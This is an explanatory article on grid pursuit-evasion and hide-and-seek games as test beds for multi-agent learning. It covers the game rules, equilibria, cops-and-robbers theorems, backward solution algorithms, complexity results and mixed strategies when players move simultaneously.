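# Two-player grid pursuit and hide-and-seek games as test beds for multi-agent learning and AI agents

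## What is a two-player grid pursuit game?

A two-player grid pursuit game is a game in which two players move from cell to cell on a small board and one of them, the pursuer, tries to catch the other, the evader. When the players cannot always see each other, the game becomes a form of hide-and-seek, and the players are called the seeker and the hider. Mathematicians began to study such chases in the early 1950s. In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers began using them as a simple setting for studying agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) that affect one another.

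### A game on a 5 by 5 board

One example is played on a five-by-five board with no walls. The pursuer starts in one corner and the evader in the opposite corner. They take turns, pursuer first, and on each turn a player moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put. Both see the whole board. If they are ever on the same cell, the pursuer has caught the evader and the game ends. If that has not happened after 20 turns each, the evader has escaped. Each player tries to maximize its reward, which is +1 for the pursuer and −1 for the evader after a capture, and the reverse after an escape. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

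The state of the game consists of the two players' positions, whose turn it is and how many turns remain. The players can occupy two different cells in 600 ways, and one of them has to move at 40 points in the game, so there are at most 24,000 states in which a player must move. What happens next depends only on the current state and the players' choices, not on earlier moves, which makes this a Markov game.

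A policy is a rule that gives a player's move, or the odds of each move, in every state. "Stay in the corner" is a policy for the evader, though a bad one. Walking to that corner, which takes the pursuer eight turns, is a best response, meaning that no other policy earns more against this opponent. Finding a best response is much easier than solving the whole game, because an opponent with a fixed policy can be treated as part of the board. Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020), in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, make the same point about chases in continuous space, where once the rules of all the other players are known, the game becomes an ordinary one-sided control problem.

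The evader in the corner would gain by running, so that pair of policies is not stable. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025), which deals with pursuit on many different maps, gives the condition for a pursuer's policy μ* and an evader's policy ν* as

V(μ, ν*) ≤ V(μ*, ν*) ≤ V(μ*, ν)

for every alternative μ and ν, in every state. Here V is the total reward the pursuer can expect. The left half means that the pursuer cannot do better by dropping μ* while the evader keeps to ν*. The right half means that the evader cannot push the pursuer's reward any lower by dropping ν*. The quantity in the middle is the game value, the result when both sides play an equilibrium. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give the same value, as *Hierarchical Decompositions of Stochastic Pursuit-Evasion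 Games* (2022) points out. In the 5 by 5 game the value for the pursuer is −1, because on an open square board a careful evader always has a safe reply to a single pursuer of the same speed.

Many versions of the game use a discount factor instead of a time limit. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for every turn the reward is delayed. With γ = 0.95, a capture ten turns away is worth about 0.6 of a capture now, so the pursuer has a reason to hurry.

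A program can learn a policy through reinforcement learning instead of following one designed by a person. It plays many games and shifts its choices towards the moves that brought more reward. In self-play, its opponents are copies of itself, earlier versions, or rivals that train alongside it, so a pursuer and an evader can both start from random moves and improve against each other.

### The choices a designer makes

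Almost every rule in the 5 by 5 game could have been different, and a small change can reverse who wins. In their survey *Multiagent Systems*, Stone and Veloso (2000) list seven things that vary between pursuit games: the definition of capture, the size and shape of the world, the legal moves, whether players move at the same time or in turn, what they can see and how far, whether the pursuers can communicate, and how the evader behaves.

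The most basic choice is which cells count as neighbours. On a square board, the players may move in four directions or, with diagonals, in eight. The computer scientist Richard Korf named these the orthogonal and the diagonal game, and *Cooperative coevolution of real predator robots and virtual robots* (2019) adopts the distinction for a chase with physical robots. Cells can also be hexagons, or the players can move along a triangular grid, as in *An Isoperimetric Inequality and Pursuit-Evasion Games on Triangular Grid Graphs* (2023). All of these are graphs, meaning sets of points with links between some of them, and a move is a step along a link. The two players can also have different moves. On the 11 by 11 board of *Hierarchical Decompositions of Stochastic Pursuit-Evasion Games*, the pursuer can go up to two cells in any of the four directions, which gives it nine moves, counting standing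 still, while the evader has five.

An evader can get stuck against the edge of the board. Some designers remove the edge by letting a player who walks off one side reappear on the opposite side, which makes the board a torus, the surface of a ring. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) uses a board of this type with 100 by 100 cells, where three pursuers have 1,000 time steps to catch two evaders. Walls inside the board, by contrast, add places to hide or get trapped.

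Exits change the evader's goal. In the 5 by 5 game it only has to survive. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) uses boards of 4 by 4, 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 cells with obstacles, and the evader has to reach one of several marked cells before the pursuer lands on the evader. Exits and obstacles on a grid sometimes approximate real terrain. *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2020) starts with a chase in a continuous region, divides the region into squares of side *h*, and marks a square as an escape cell if it overlaps an escape area. A smaller *h* makes the map more accurate but the game much larger.

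Capture has several definitions. The pursuer may have to land on the evader's cell, or only get close enough that the evader is inside a capture zone. In the older games with many pursuers, the pursuers had to surround the evader so that it had no free cell to move to.

Players may take turns or move simultaneously. Taking turns lets each player respond to the other's last move, whereas players who move simultaneously have to guess each other's moves and can benefit from being unpredictable. Practical concerns sometimes decide which is used. In the robot experiment in *Cooperative coevolution of real predator robots and virtual robots*, the evader moves first and the pursuers follow one by one in a fixed order, partly because this makes collisions easier to avoid.

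How much each player can see affects the mathematics more than any other design choice. In the 5 by 5 game, both players know the state. In *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016), the pursuer starts with only a probability for each of the evader's possible positions. *R2PS* (2025) also sets pursuers with limited sight against an evader that sees everything, and treats this as the worst case that a pursuer should prepare for. Weintraub and colleagues quote Rufus Isaacs, the mathematician who founded the field, as calling games with restricted information "the most vital area for future research".

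Finally, the designer decides how far the players' interests align. In a chase their interests are opposed, but if both players receive +1 for landing on the same cell, they share a goal and have to find each other. Interests can also be mixed. If both players in a chase also receive a small fuel penalty for every step, the evader still wants to get away, but both lose from a long chase, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

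"Two-player" refers to the number of sides that have their own interests and make their own decisions, which can differ from the number of pieces on the board. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* treats a team of pursuers as a single player because the team has one reward and chooses its moves jointly. If each pursuer decides separately, with its own view of the board, the game has more than two players, even though the pieces are the same.

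### Where the games come from

The theory of pursuit games started with continuous motion. Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, in 1948, and wrote his first paper, *Games of Pursuit*, in November 1951. According to Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, that paper already contained rudimentary forms of dynamic programming and of backward analysis, which is reasoning from the end of a game towards its beginning. Isaacs called these contests differential games because differential equations describe how the players move. His 1954 memorandum *Differential Games II* dealt with their mathematical definition, but hardly anyone outside RAND could read this work until his book *Differential Games* came out in 1965.

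Isaacs's best-known example is the homicidal chauffeur, in which a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an empty car park. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can turn more sharply. The problem is to find the positions from which the driver can force a hit, and how long the pedestrian can delay it. The payoff is the time to capture, which the driver tries to minimize and the pedestrian tries to maximize.

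The 1951 paper also included a chase on a grid. As The Magnet's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* recounts, Isaacs imagined a police car chasing a car full of criminals on an endless square lattice of streets. The police car is twice as fast but may not turn left or make a U-turn. Isaacs showed that the police can catch the criminals if the criminals' car starts on any of 69 squares around the police car, and that the criminals can escape from anywhere else. Complete solutions like this one, which cover every starting square, later made grid games attractive as test beds.

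Pursuit on graphs has a separate origin, in caving. Fomin and Thilikos (2008), in *An annotated bibliography on guaranteed graph searching*, trace it to an article in a cavers' journal about finding an explorer lost in a system of dark caves. In 1976 the mathematician Torrence Parsons made this a precise problem by asking how many searchers are needed to guarantee finding the explorer, whatever the explorer does. The searchers cannot see the explorer, who can move at any speed. Nikolai Petrov later posed much the same problem independently in the Soviet Union.

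Cops and robbers, a somewhat independent line of work, is closer to the 5 by 5 game. Cops and a robber stand on the points of a graph, see each other, and take turns moving along a link or staying put. Richard Nowakowski and Peter Winkler, and separately Alain Quilliot, worked out which graphs a single cop can always win on. The 5 by 5 game is cops and robbers on a square grid, with a clock and fixed starting corners added.

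Pursuit games in artificial intelligence began with a Boeing technical report, *On Optimal Cooperation of Knowledge Sources* (Benda, Jagannathan and Dodhiawala, 1986). In its pursuit domain, also known as predator-prey, four predators on a grid tried to surround one prey from four sides. The prey moved at random and sometimes stood still, which made it slower than the predators. Because it had no goal opposed to theirs, this was not strictly a two-player game. It tested how well the four predators worked together.

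In 1992 Korf gave each predator a simple rule that combined a pull towards the prey with a push away from the other predators. The predators closed in from different sides without any explicit plan, and he concluded that deliberate cooperation was rarely necessary in the pursuit domain. Stone and Veloso remark that if this were true in general, there would be no point in studying the domain further, and they cite later work by Thomas Haynes and Sandip Sen in which Korf's rules failed on other versions of the game. One of the gaps Stone and Veloso saw in 2000 was the lack of a prey that actively tries to escape, which would make the game a contest.

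### Why researchers use such small games

The main reason is that a computer can solve these games exactly. Isaacs's backward analysis solves the 5 by 5 game by starting with the pursuer's last turn. If the evader is next to the pursuer, the value is +1; otherwise the evader has escaped and the value is −1. The analysis then works back one turn at a time, giving each state the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is. With 24,000 states and at most five moves in each, this takes no more than 120,000 look-ups, which an ordinary laptop does in a moment. For games without a clock, the usual method is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states one move away until the values converge. This is practical for the 11 by 11 board, which has at most 14,641 pairs of positions.

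This advantage disappears quickly as games grow. Four pursuers and one evader can be arranged in up to 26 billion ways on the same 11 by 11 board. Five players on the 100 by 100 torus have about 10²⁰ arrangements, which is too many to tabulate. Most exact results therefore concern one pursuer and one evader on a small board, and claims about larger games usually rest on comparing one learned policy with another.

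Small games also need little computation. A game of 40 moves takes almost none beyond the players' own choices, so a researcher can train the same learner many times from different random starts, or change one rule and run everything again. Stone and Veloso call the pursuit domain a "toy domain" and value it because it is flexible and easy to understand, but they turn to robot soccer for the full complexity of a real task.

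People can also follow these games, and a whole game fits on a page. A researcher can check the moves against a table of exact values to see where a player went wrong. For example, if a trained evader starts in the far corner and still loses, the researcher can find the move that took it from a state of value −1 to a state of value +1.

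## Who should win when both players see everything?

In the 5 by 5 game, the evader can escape a single pursuer indefinitely. This depends on two rules: players move only up, down, left or right, and they may stay put. If they can also move diagonally, the pursuer wins from every starting position. If they have to move on every turn, the winner depends on whether the distance between them is odd or even.

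The proofs below assume one pursuer, players who take turns, no time limit, and a rectangular board with at least two rows and two columns. The pursuer wins if both players are ever on the same cell.

### Four directions, with rests

The closed neighbourhood of a cell is the cell itself plus all the cells one move away, so it contains every cell where a player starting there could be after one turn. Suppose the pursuer has just moved to cell *p* and the evader is on a different cell *e*. To avoid capture on the pursuer's next move, the evader must end its turn on a cell that is in the closed neighbourhood of *e* but not in that of *p*.

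Suppose the pursuer is at *p* and the evader is at *e*, with the evader to move. If *p* is not next to *e*, the evader can safely stay where it is. If *p* is next to *e* in the same row, the evader can move to a cell directly above or below *e*, since the board has at least two rows. That cell is two moves from *p*, so the pursuer cannot reach it on its next turn. The same argument works with rows and columns swapped. No cell's closed neighbourhood therefore lies inside another's, and the evader always has a safe reply. The pursuer wins only if the game starts with the evader next to it and the pursuer to move.

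The proof also gives the evader a simple policy that requires no planning ahead or running. It can rest until the pursuer is next to it and then step at a right angle to the line between them. The condition of two rows and two columns matters because in a corridor one cell wide the evader cannot sidestep, and the pursuer wins by walking towards it.

Adding a second pursuer lets the pursuers win. The two have to drive the evader to the edge of the board, because surrounding it takes three pursuers in the interior but only two at a border or in a corner (*Cops and robber on grids and tori*, 2017). If both sides play perfectly and the pursuers choose good starting cells, the chase on a board of *m* by *n* cells takes ⌊(*m* + *n*)/2⌋ − 1 rounds (*The capture time of grids*, 2010). This gives four rounds on the 5 by 5 board and nine on a 10 by 10 board.

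### Diagonal moves

If both players can move like chess kings, to any of the eight surrounding cells, or stay put, an evader in a corner can reach only four cells, including its own. A pursuer on the cell diagonally next to the corner can reach all four, so the evader has no safe reply.

Cell *w* dominates cell *v* if the closed neighbourhood of *v* lies inside that of *w*. Nowakowski, Winkler and Quilliot used this idea in their test for cop-win graphs, on which one pursuer can always win. The test removes a cell that another cell dominates, then repeats this on the remaining cells. The pursuer wins if this process can reduce the board to a single cell.

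To see why, suppose the pursuer can win on the board without *v*. On the full board it plays the same way, treating the evader as if it were on *w* whenever it is on *v*. The evader's imagined moves are always legal, because every cell within one move of *v* is also within one move of *w*. Eventually the pursuer lands on the evader's imagined cell. If the evader is really there, the pursuer has won. Otherwise the evader is on *v* and the pursuer is on *w*, so the pursuer can reach every cell the evader can reach and wins on its next turn.

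The reverse also holds. If at least two cells remain and none dominates another, the evader has a safe reply to every pursuer move on the remaining cells, by the same argument as in the four-direction game. These replies also work on the full board if the evader treats a pursuer on a removed cell as if it were on the cell that dominates it.

With diagonal moves, each cell in the top row is dominated by the cell directly below it. Removing dominated cells one at a time eliminates the top row, then the next, until only one row is left. The end cell of that row is dominated by its neighbour, so the row also shrinks to a single cell, and the pursuer wins.

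The pursuer also wins quickly. On each turn, it moves one row closer to the evader unless they already share a row, and does the same for columns. The evader can run only until it reaches the edge. The pursuer needs four moves when the players start in opposite corners of the 5 by 5 board.

Dismantling also shows who wins on four-direction boards with walls. Neighbouring cells on such a board never share a neighbour, so a cell can dominate only dead ends. Removing dead ends one by one reduces the board to a single cell exactly when the board has no loops. One pursuer therefore wins in a maze without loops, but the evader can avoid capture if it reaches even one open two-by-two block, or a pillar to run around, in time.

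### No staying put

In the third version, players move in four directions and must move on every turn. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, each move takes a player to a cell of the other colour. The distance between the players, counted in moves, is odd when they are on different colours and even when they are on the same colour. Both players change colour between one of the pursuer's turns and the next, so the distance on the pursuer's turns is either always odd or always even.

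If the distance between the players is even at the start of the pursuer's turn, the pursuer never catches the evader. To land on the evader, the pursuer has to start its turn at distance one, which is odd. The evader could still lose by stepping onto the pursuer's cell, but every cell has at least two neighbours, so the evader can always move elsewhere.

If the distance between the players is odd, the pursuer wins. Gromovikov, Kinnersley and Seamone (2018) prove this in *Fully Active Cops and Robbers* with a simple rule. On each turn, the pursuer reduces the larger of the row gap and the column gap by one. One gap is always larger because the two add up to the distance, which is odd whenever it is the pursuer's turn.

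After that move, the evader can restore the larger gap only by stepping away from the pursuer. The edges of the board limit how often it can do this, so it eventually has to step towards the pursuer, and the larger gap shrinks for good. This repeats until one gap is one and the other is zero, and the pursuer lands on the evader.

On the board, the pursuer first reaches a diagonal position, where the row and column gaps are equal after its move. It can then return to a diagonal position after each evader move, following at the same distance if the evader steps away and moving closer if the evader steps closer. If the evader holds out as long as it can, the chase ends with the evader in a corner, the pursuer diagonally next to it, and the evader to move. Both of the evader's moves lead to a cell next to the pursuer. In the game with rests, the evader would stay in the corner.

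On the 5 by 5 board, players who start in opposite corners are eight moves apart, so the evader escapes. If the evader starts one cell closer, seven moves away, the pursuer catches it within seven moves. The pursuer also catches it if the evader moves first, or if the board has one more column, which puts the corners nine moves apart.

The table shows how much the rules matter on a 10 by 10 board, where there are 9,900 ways to put the players on two different cells.

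| Legal moves | The pursuer, moving first, wins | Winning starts out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Four directions or staying put | only if it starts next to the evader | 360 |
| Eight directions or staying put | always | 9,900 |
| Four directions, no staying put | if the distance is odd | 5,000 |

In the version that Gromovikov and colleagues study, the evader chooses its starting cell after the pursuer. On a four-direction board, it picks a cell at an even distance from the pursuer, so one pursuer is not enough to catch it. Two pursuers are enough, because if they start on neighbouring cells, one of them is at an odd distance from the evader.

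A ban on rests sometimes hurts the pursuers. It cannot hurt a lone pursuer who would win with rests allowed. For any *k* of at least two, however, Gromovikov and colleagues construct graphs on which *k* pursuers win if rests are allowed but 2*k* are needed if they are not. Doubling the team is always enough, because the pursuers can work in pairs on neighbouring cells and swap places whenever the original strategy calls for a rest.

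### Solving a game backwards

The backward analysis of the 5 by 5 game also works without a clock, and on boards with irregular walls or unusual moves, if it starts from the captures. *Some Game Theoretic Remarks on Two-Player Generalized Cops and Robbers Games* (2020) gives the procedure as an algorithm that labels each state with *T*, the total number of moves by both players until capture under perfect play.

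The algorithm first labels every capture state 0 and every other state ∞. It then repeatedly goes through the states still labelled ∞ and updates their labels. If the pursuer is to move, the new label is 1 plus the smallest label among the next states. If the evader is to move, it is 1 plus the largest, so the state stays at ∞ as long as at least one move leads to a state labelled ∞. The algorithm stops when a full pass changes nothing, and the evader can escape forever from every state still labelled ∞.

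Suppose the evader is in a corner, the pursuer is diagonally next to it, and it is the evader's turn. If the evader must move, both of its moves lead to states labelled 1, so the current state is labelled 2. If it can stay put, doing so leads to a state labelled ∞, so the current state's label remains ∞. In the four-direction game with rests, the algorithm adds no new labels after its first pass because the evader always has a safe reply.

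The labels also give both players a policy. The pursuer moves to the state with the smallest label and the evader to the state with the largest. *Characterizations and algorithms for generalized Cops and Robbers games* (2017) applies this kind of labelling to a broad family of pursuit games whose rules can set each player's legal moves separately for every position.

On a board with *n* cells, each player can be in *n* positions and it can be either player's turn, which makes 2*n*² states. That is 20,000 on a 10 by 10 board. The 5 by 5 board has 1,250 states, compared with 24,000 in the version with a clock, because a state no longer includes the number of turns left.

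### An algorithm for simultaneous moves

If both players move at once, there is no turn to record, and a state is just a pair of positions. But the labelling rule no longer applies, because neither player can respond to the other's move. Lu and colleagues, in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, adapt the backward method to this case with a dynamic programming algorithm, which builds the solution of each state from states already solved. It computes a number *D* for each pair of positions, the number of steps the pursuer needs. In the simplest case, with one pursuer, it works as follows:

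1. Set *D* to 0 for every pair of positions that counts as a capture and to ∞ for every other pair. Put the capture pairs in a queue.
2. Take the first pair from the queue. Call the pursuer's cell *p*, the evader's cell *e* and the pair's number *d*.
3. Find the cells *e′* from which the evader can move to *e* and has nothing better to do if the pursuer goes to *p*. These are the cells from which every possible move of the evader leads to a cell whose pair with *p* has a number of at most *d*.
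4. For each such *e′*, and for each cell *p′* from which the pursuer can reach *p*, check the pair (*p′*, *e′*). If its number is still ∞, set it to *d* + 1 and add the pair to the end of the queue.
5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

The pursuer then chooses the cell that minimizes the largest *D* the evader can bring about, while the evader chooses the cell that maximizes the smallest *D* the pursuer can bring about.

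Each pair enters the queue at most once, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. An older marking algorithm can take time proportional to the square of that number. For two pursuers on a map of 500 points, which has 125 million states, the main computation took about ten seconds on a desktop processor.

If the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither player chooses at random, the algorithm provably finds one, and the value of each state is γ^*D*, where γ is the discount factor. The condition is necessary because step 3 lets the evader choose its best response as if it knew the pursuer's move in advance. *D* is therefore the number of steps in which the pursuer can guarantee a capture even if it announces every move. In a pure equilibrium, hiding a move brings no advantage, so γ^*D* is the true value.

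The condition fails in the game with diagonal moves if both players move at once and the pursuer has to land on the evader. For example, when the evader is in a corner and the pursuer is diagonally next to it, the evader can end its move on any of four cells, all within the pursuer's reach. The evader can avoid capture on that move if it knows the pursuer's choice, but the pursuer can capture it if it knows the evader's. The algorithm leaves *D* at ∞, which corresponds to a value of 0, yet a pursuer that picks one of the four cells at random has a one in four chance of an immediate capture. Without a pure equilibrium, a finite *D* still guarantees capture, but random moves might bring it sooner.

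In the experiments without exits in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, the pursuers capture the evader when at least half of them are next to it, so one is enough in a team of two. Under this rule, two pursuers can always catch the evader on every map in the main tests. The exact policies serve as opponents for a neural network during training and also make it possible to test simple strategies.

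One such strategy is for both pursuers to take the shortest path to the evader. They caught the exact evader in all 500 games on a 10 by 10 grid, but in only 17% of games on the map of the board game Scotland Yard and 2% on a street map of the Hollywood Walk of Fame. Pursuers that only follow shortest paths can get stuck chasing the evader in a loop. An open grid is a weak test of a pursuer under these rules, since a crude chaser catches the evader there as often as a perfect one.

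### Why more pursuers make the problem harder

If the players take turns, a game with *k* pursuers on a board of *n* cells has at most 2*n*^(*k*+1) states. On a 10 by 10 board, that is 2 million states for two pursuers, 200 million for three and 200 trillion for six. For any fixed number of pursuers, this bound is polynomial in *n*, so a computer can determine the winner in polynomial time. *Cops against a cheating robber* (2024) credits Berarducci and Intrigila with the first proof of this.

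The situation changes if the number of pursuers is part of the question. Kinnersley (2013), in *Cops and Robbers is EXPTIME-complete*, proves that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide, for any graph and any number *k*, whether *k* pursuers can always catch the evader. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the input. The EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them.

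The labelling algorithm shows that the problem belongs to EXPTIME. Kinnersley proves that it is as hard as any problem in that class by translating another EXPTIME-complete game into a chase. In that game, two players each own some of the true-or-false variables in a logical formula. They take turns, and on each turn a player can change one variable they own. Player A wins if the formula ever becomes true.

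In the chase, each variable has its own pursuer, whose position shows whether the variable is true or false. The pursuers play as A and change A's variables by moving. The evader plays as B and changes one of B's variables by threatening to run to a refuge, where no pursuer can catch it, so that the only defence is for a particular pursuer to switch position. When the formula is true, the pursuers guard every way out and catch the evader. Kinnersley first builds this chase in a version where only one pursuer moves per turn and some links do not allow captures, and then translates it into ordinary cops and robbers. A formula with *ℓ* variables takes *ℓ* + 3 pursuers.

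Goldstein and Reingold conjectured this result in 1995 but could prove it only for graphs with one-way links or for games with given starting positions. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* cites their paper for the hardness of pursuit, but Kinnersley proved the result for ordinary graphs with free starting positions. *Bounds on the length of a game of Cops and Robbers* (2017) later derived Kinnersley's result from the version with one-way links. It also shows that for two or more pursuers, the longest games can grow as fast as *n*^(*k*+1), so on some graphs a perfectly played chase is very long.

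These results concern the worst graphs, and grids are far from the worst. Aigner and Fromme proved in 1984 that three pursuers are always enough on a planar graph, which is one that can be drawn on paper without links crossing. Every four-direction board is planar, with or without walls, so no board needs more than three pursuers if players may stay in place. Finding a large team's fastest capture exactly still takes a lot of computation. For six pursuers, *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* therefore splits the team into three pairs and gives each pair the exact two-pursuer policy. This is fast and works well in practice, but it is not guaranteed to be optimal.

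### Exits, guards and refuges

In some pursuit games, the evader wins by reaching a target. *The guarding game is E-complete* (Šámal and Valla, 2011) studies a game in which guards protect a region they never leave. The intruder wins by moving to a cell in the region with no guard on it. There is no capture, so the guards win by keeping the intruder out forever.

Suppose one guard protects the bottom row of a four-direction board. The intruder is *h* rows above the bottom row, the players are *g* columns apart, and the intruder is to move. If *g* is at least *h*, the intruder wins by walking straight down, because it arrives on its *h*th move, when the guard has had only *h* − 1 moves to cover *g* columns. If *g* is smaller than *h*, the guard can keep it smaller. When the intruder moves down, the guard moves one column closer, and when the intruder moves sideways, the guard follows. One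 guard that starts close enough can therefore protect a row of any length. In the game of Šámal and Valla, the guards choose their cells after the intruder, so a single guard can start in the intruder's column.

The backward method still works when the game has exits. With *c* guards there are at most 2*n*^(*c*+1) positions, so an intruder that can win can do so in fewer turns than that. If the players take turns, a game with both an exit and captures needs two passes, one working backwards from the captures and the other from the exits. Positions that neither pass reaches are standoffs, in which the evader can avoid capture but cannot get out.

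The difficulty of solving the guarding game depends on where the intruder can walk. With any number of guards, the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the intruder's area is a path, but NP-complete, and so probably not solvable in polynomial time, if the area is a tree. Šámal and Valla prove that on general graphs with one-way links it is complete for E, a class of problems solvable in exponential time. Pursuit games in continuous space can also be hard. *Escaping a Polygon* (2020) cites a proof that a chase to a goal point among solid obstacles in three dimensions is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

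With simultaneous moves, *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* replaces the exact algorithm with a heuristic. A pursuer can block an exit if its shortest path there is no longer than the evader's. The heuristic assigns each pursuer a different exit, covering as many exits as it can and starting with those nearest the evader. The pursuers then head for their exits, and the evader heads for the nearest exit that nobody can block. This takes little computation, but one pursuer can sometimes guard several exits, and the heuristic assigns it only one. If every cell in the bottom row were an exit, for example, the heuristic would assign a lone guard to one cell, although the guard could hold the whole row by following the intruder.

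In some games, reaching the goal earns the evader a reward but does not make it safe. *Non-cooperative Multi-agent Systems with Exploring Agents* (Etesami and Straehle, 2020) uses a rabbit-hole game in which a fox chases a rabbit on a grid. The rabbit gets 0.3 points for reaching a hole, but the fox can follow it in. If the fox catches the rabbit, the fox gains 2 points and the rabbit loses 2. Both see the whole board and move simultaneously, 12 times each. The game is not zero-sum, because the fox loses nothing when the rabbit reaches a hole.

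The players in this model choose better moves more often than worse ones, with probabilities calculated backward from the last move. In the resulting policies, the rabbit usually entered the hole when the fox was far from the entrance, while the fox tried to stay close to both the rabbit and the entrance. This fits the scoring, because the rabbit gains from going for the prize only if doing so raises its risk of capture by less than 15 percentage points (0.3 is 15% of 2). Over ten rounds from random starting positions, the rabbit averaged 0.06 points and the fox 0, which is consistent with two visits to the hole and no captures. Ten rounds are too few to estimate how often a fox like this would catch the rabbit.

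## What changes when players move at once or cannot see each other?

The exact results above mostly concern players who take turns and see the whole board. If players move at the same time, each has to choose without knowing the other's choice. If they cannot see each other, each has to guess where the other is. In both cases an opponent can exploit a predictable player, so the best policy often involves chance.

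### Moving at the same time

Simultaneous moves do not change every game. On an open board where players can move in four directions or stay put, the evader can always reach a cell that the pursuer cannot reach on the same move. It doesn't need to know the pursuer's next move to do this, so it is still never caught. Chance starts to matter when the evader can run out of such cells.

The smallest example is a 2 by 2 board on which both players must move up, down, left or right in every round. The pursuer starts in the top left corner and the evader in the bottom right, so each can move to the top right or the bottom left cell. If both pick the same cell, the pursuer catches the evader. If they pick different cells, they end up in opposite corners again and face the same kind of choice.

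When the players take turns, the odd-or-even rule for games without rests determines who wins this game. They are two moves apart, so the evader escapes if the pursuer moves first and loses at once if it moves first itself.

With simultaneous moves, suppose a capture is worth 1 to the pursuer, with a discount of γ for each further round, and call the value of the game *V*. The pursuer's rewards are then:

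| | Evader goes to top right | Evader goes to bottom left |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursuer goes to top right** | 1 | γ*V* |
| **Pursuer goes to bottom left** | γ*V* | 1 |

If the evader prefers one cell, the pursuer gains by going there. If the pursuer prefers one cell, the evader gains by going to the other. The only equilibrium is for both to pick each cell half the time. This is a mixed strategy, a policy that chooses among moves at random with fixed odds. The pursuer then has an even chance of a capture in each round, whatever the evader does, so

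*V* = ½ · 1 + ½ · γ*V*, which gives *V* = 1/(2 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the value is 1/1.1, or about 0.909. The average chase lasts two rounds, and the evader survives ten rounds about once in a thousand games.

A pursuer that always moves clockwise never catches an evader that does the same, so its reward drops from 0.909 to 0. A smaller bias lowers the reward less. If the pursuer moves clockwise 60% of the time, an evader that always moves clockwise has a 40% chance of being caught in each round, and the pursuer's reward is 0.4/(1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.870. The loss of about 0.04 is the pursuer's exploitability.

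The rules matter as much here as they do in the turn-based game. If players may rest, the evader can always stay in or move to the corner opposite the pursuer's current position, and the value is 0. If diagonal moves are legal too, each player can reach all four cells in every round, so the chance of a capture is one in four per round and the value at γ = 0.9 is about 0.769. In the original game, players who start on neighbouring cells never land on the same cell, because they are always on opposite chessboard colours. They can swap places, which some designers count as a capture.

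On larger boards the odds differ from state to state, and a computer has to find them. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) describes the version of value iteration that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced for such games in 1953. For each state, the method builds a table like the one above, where each entry is the immediate reward plus γ times the current estimate of the next state's value. The new estimate is the most the pursuer can earn with a mixed strategy against the evader's best reply. In the 2 by 2 game, the estimates are 0, 0.5, 0.725, 0.826, 0.872 and so on, approaching 0.909.

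When players move at once, updating each state requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, whereas with turns it only requires taking the largest or smallest of a few numbers. A 7 by 7 grid has 2,401 states with one pursuer and one evader, and 117,649 with two pursuers. Kumar and colleagues therefore solve the game exactly only for one evader and one or two pursuers. For larger teams, a program searches a few moves ahead during play and uses those exact solutions to suggest moves and estimate how the game will end. In their tests on two 7 by 7 grids, the Scotland Yard board, and a street map of Atlanta, this method beat learned pursuers and pursuers with hand-written rules.

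An evader that learns the pursuers' next move before choosing its own can have a large advantage. *R2PS* tests the same pair of trained pursuers against an evader that moves at the same time as they do and one that knows their move first. On the Hollywood Walk of Fame map, the pursuers caught the simultaneous evader in 90% of games and the one that knew their move in 38%. On the Scotland Yard map the figures were 100% and 76%, and on an open 10 by 10 grid they were 100% for both.

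An evader's foreknowledge hurts crude pursuers much more. The shortest-path strategy always caught an evader that moved simultaneously on the 10 by 10 grid, but in *R2PS* it never caught one with foreknowledge, even though the pursuers could see the whole board.

### Hiding once

The simplest game with an unseen opponent has a single round. The hider picks one of *n* places, the seeker looks in one, and the seeker wins if they match. If either player picks every place with equal probability, the seeker wins with probability 1/*n* whatever the other player does. When both play this way, neither can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. On a 5 by 5 board with 25 cells, the hider then escapes 96% of the time.

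A hide-and-seek game with two places is the same as matching pennies, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. *Alignment Games* (2025) makes this comparison for hider-and-searcher games. The 2 by 2 chase is matching pennies repeated until the players' choices match.

Any preference for some cells over others makes the hider easier to find. If it picks a favourite corner of the 5 by 5 board 20% of the time, a seeker that has noticed can look there and win 20% of the time, instead of the 4% it would win if the hider chose uniformly. Choosing uniformly is hard because people and language models both have favourite places.

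Choosing uniformly at random is not always best. In 1953 John von Neumann analysed a game in which the hider picks a cell of a square matrix and the seeker searches a whole row or column. Each cell holds a positive number, which the seeker wins if the hider is there and the search covers that cell. The hider should favour cells with small numbers, but spread its choices so that no row or column carries too much of the risk.

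Von Neumann showed that this game is equivalent to the assignment problem, which asks for the best way to match workers to jobs. The hider picks the set of cells, with exactly one in each row and each column, that has the largest sum of 1/*a*, where *a* is the number in the cell. It then hides in each of those cells with probability proportional to 1/*a*. The value of the game is 1 divided by that sum.

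Suppose the matrix has 1 and 2 in its top row and 2 and 3 in its bottom row. The reciprocals on the diagonal from top left to bottom right add up to 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, while those on the other diagonal add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The hider therefore uses the first diagonal, choosing the cell with the 1 three quarters of the time and the cell with the 3 one quarter of the time. Every row and column then earns the seeker 0.75 on average, so no choice is better than another.

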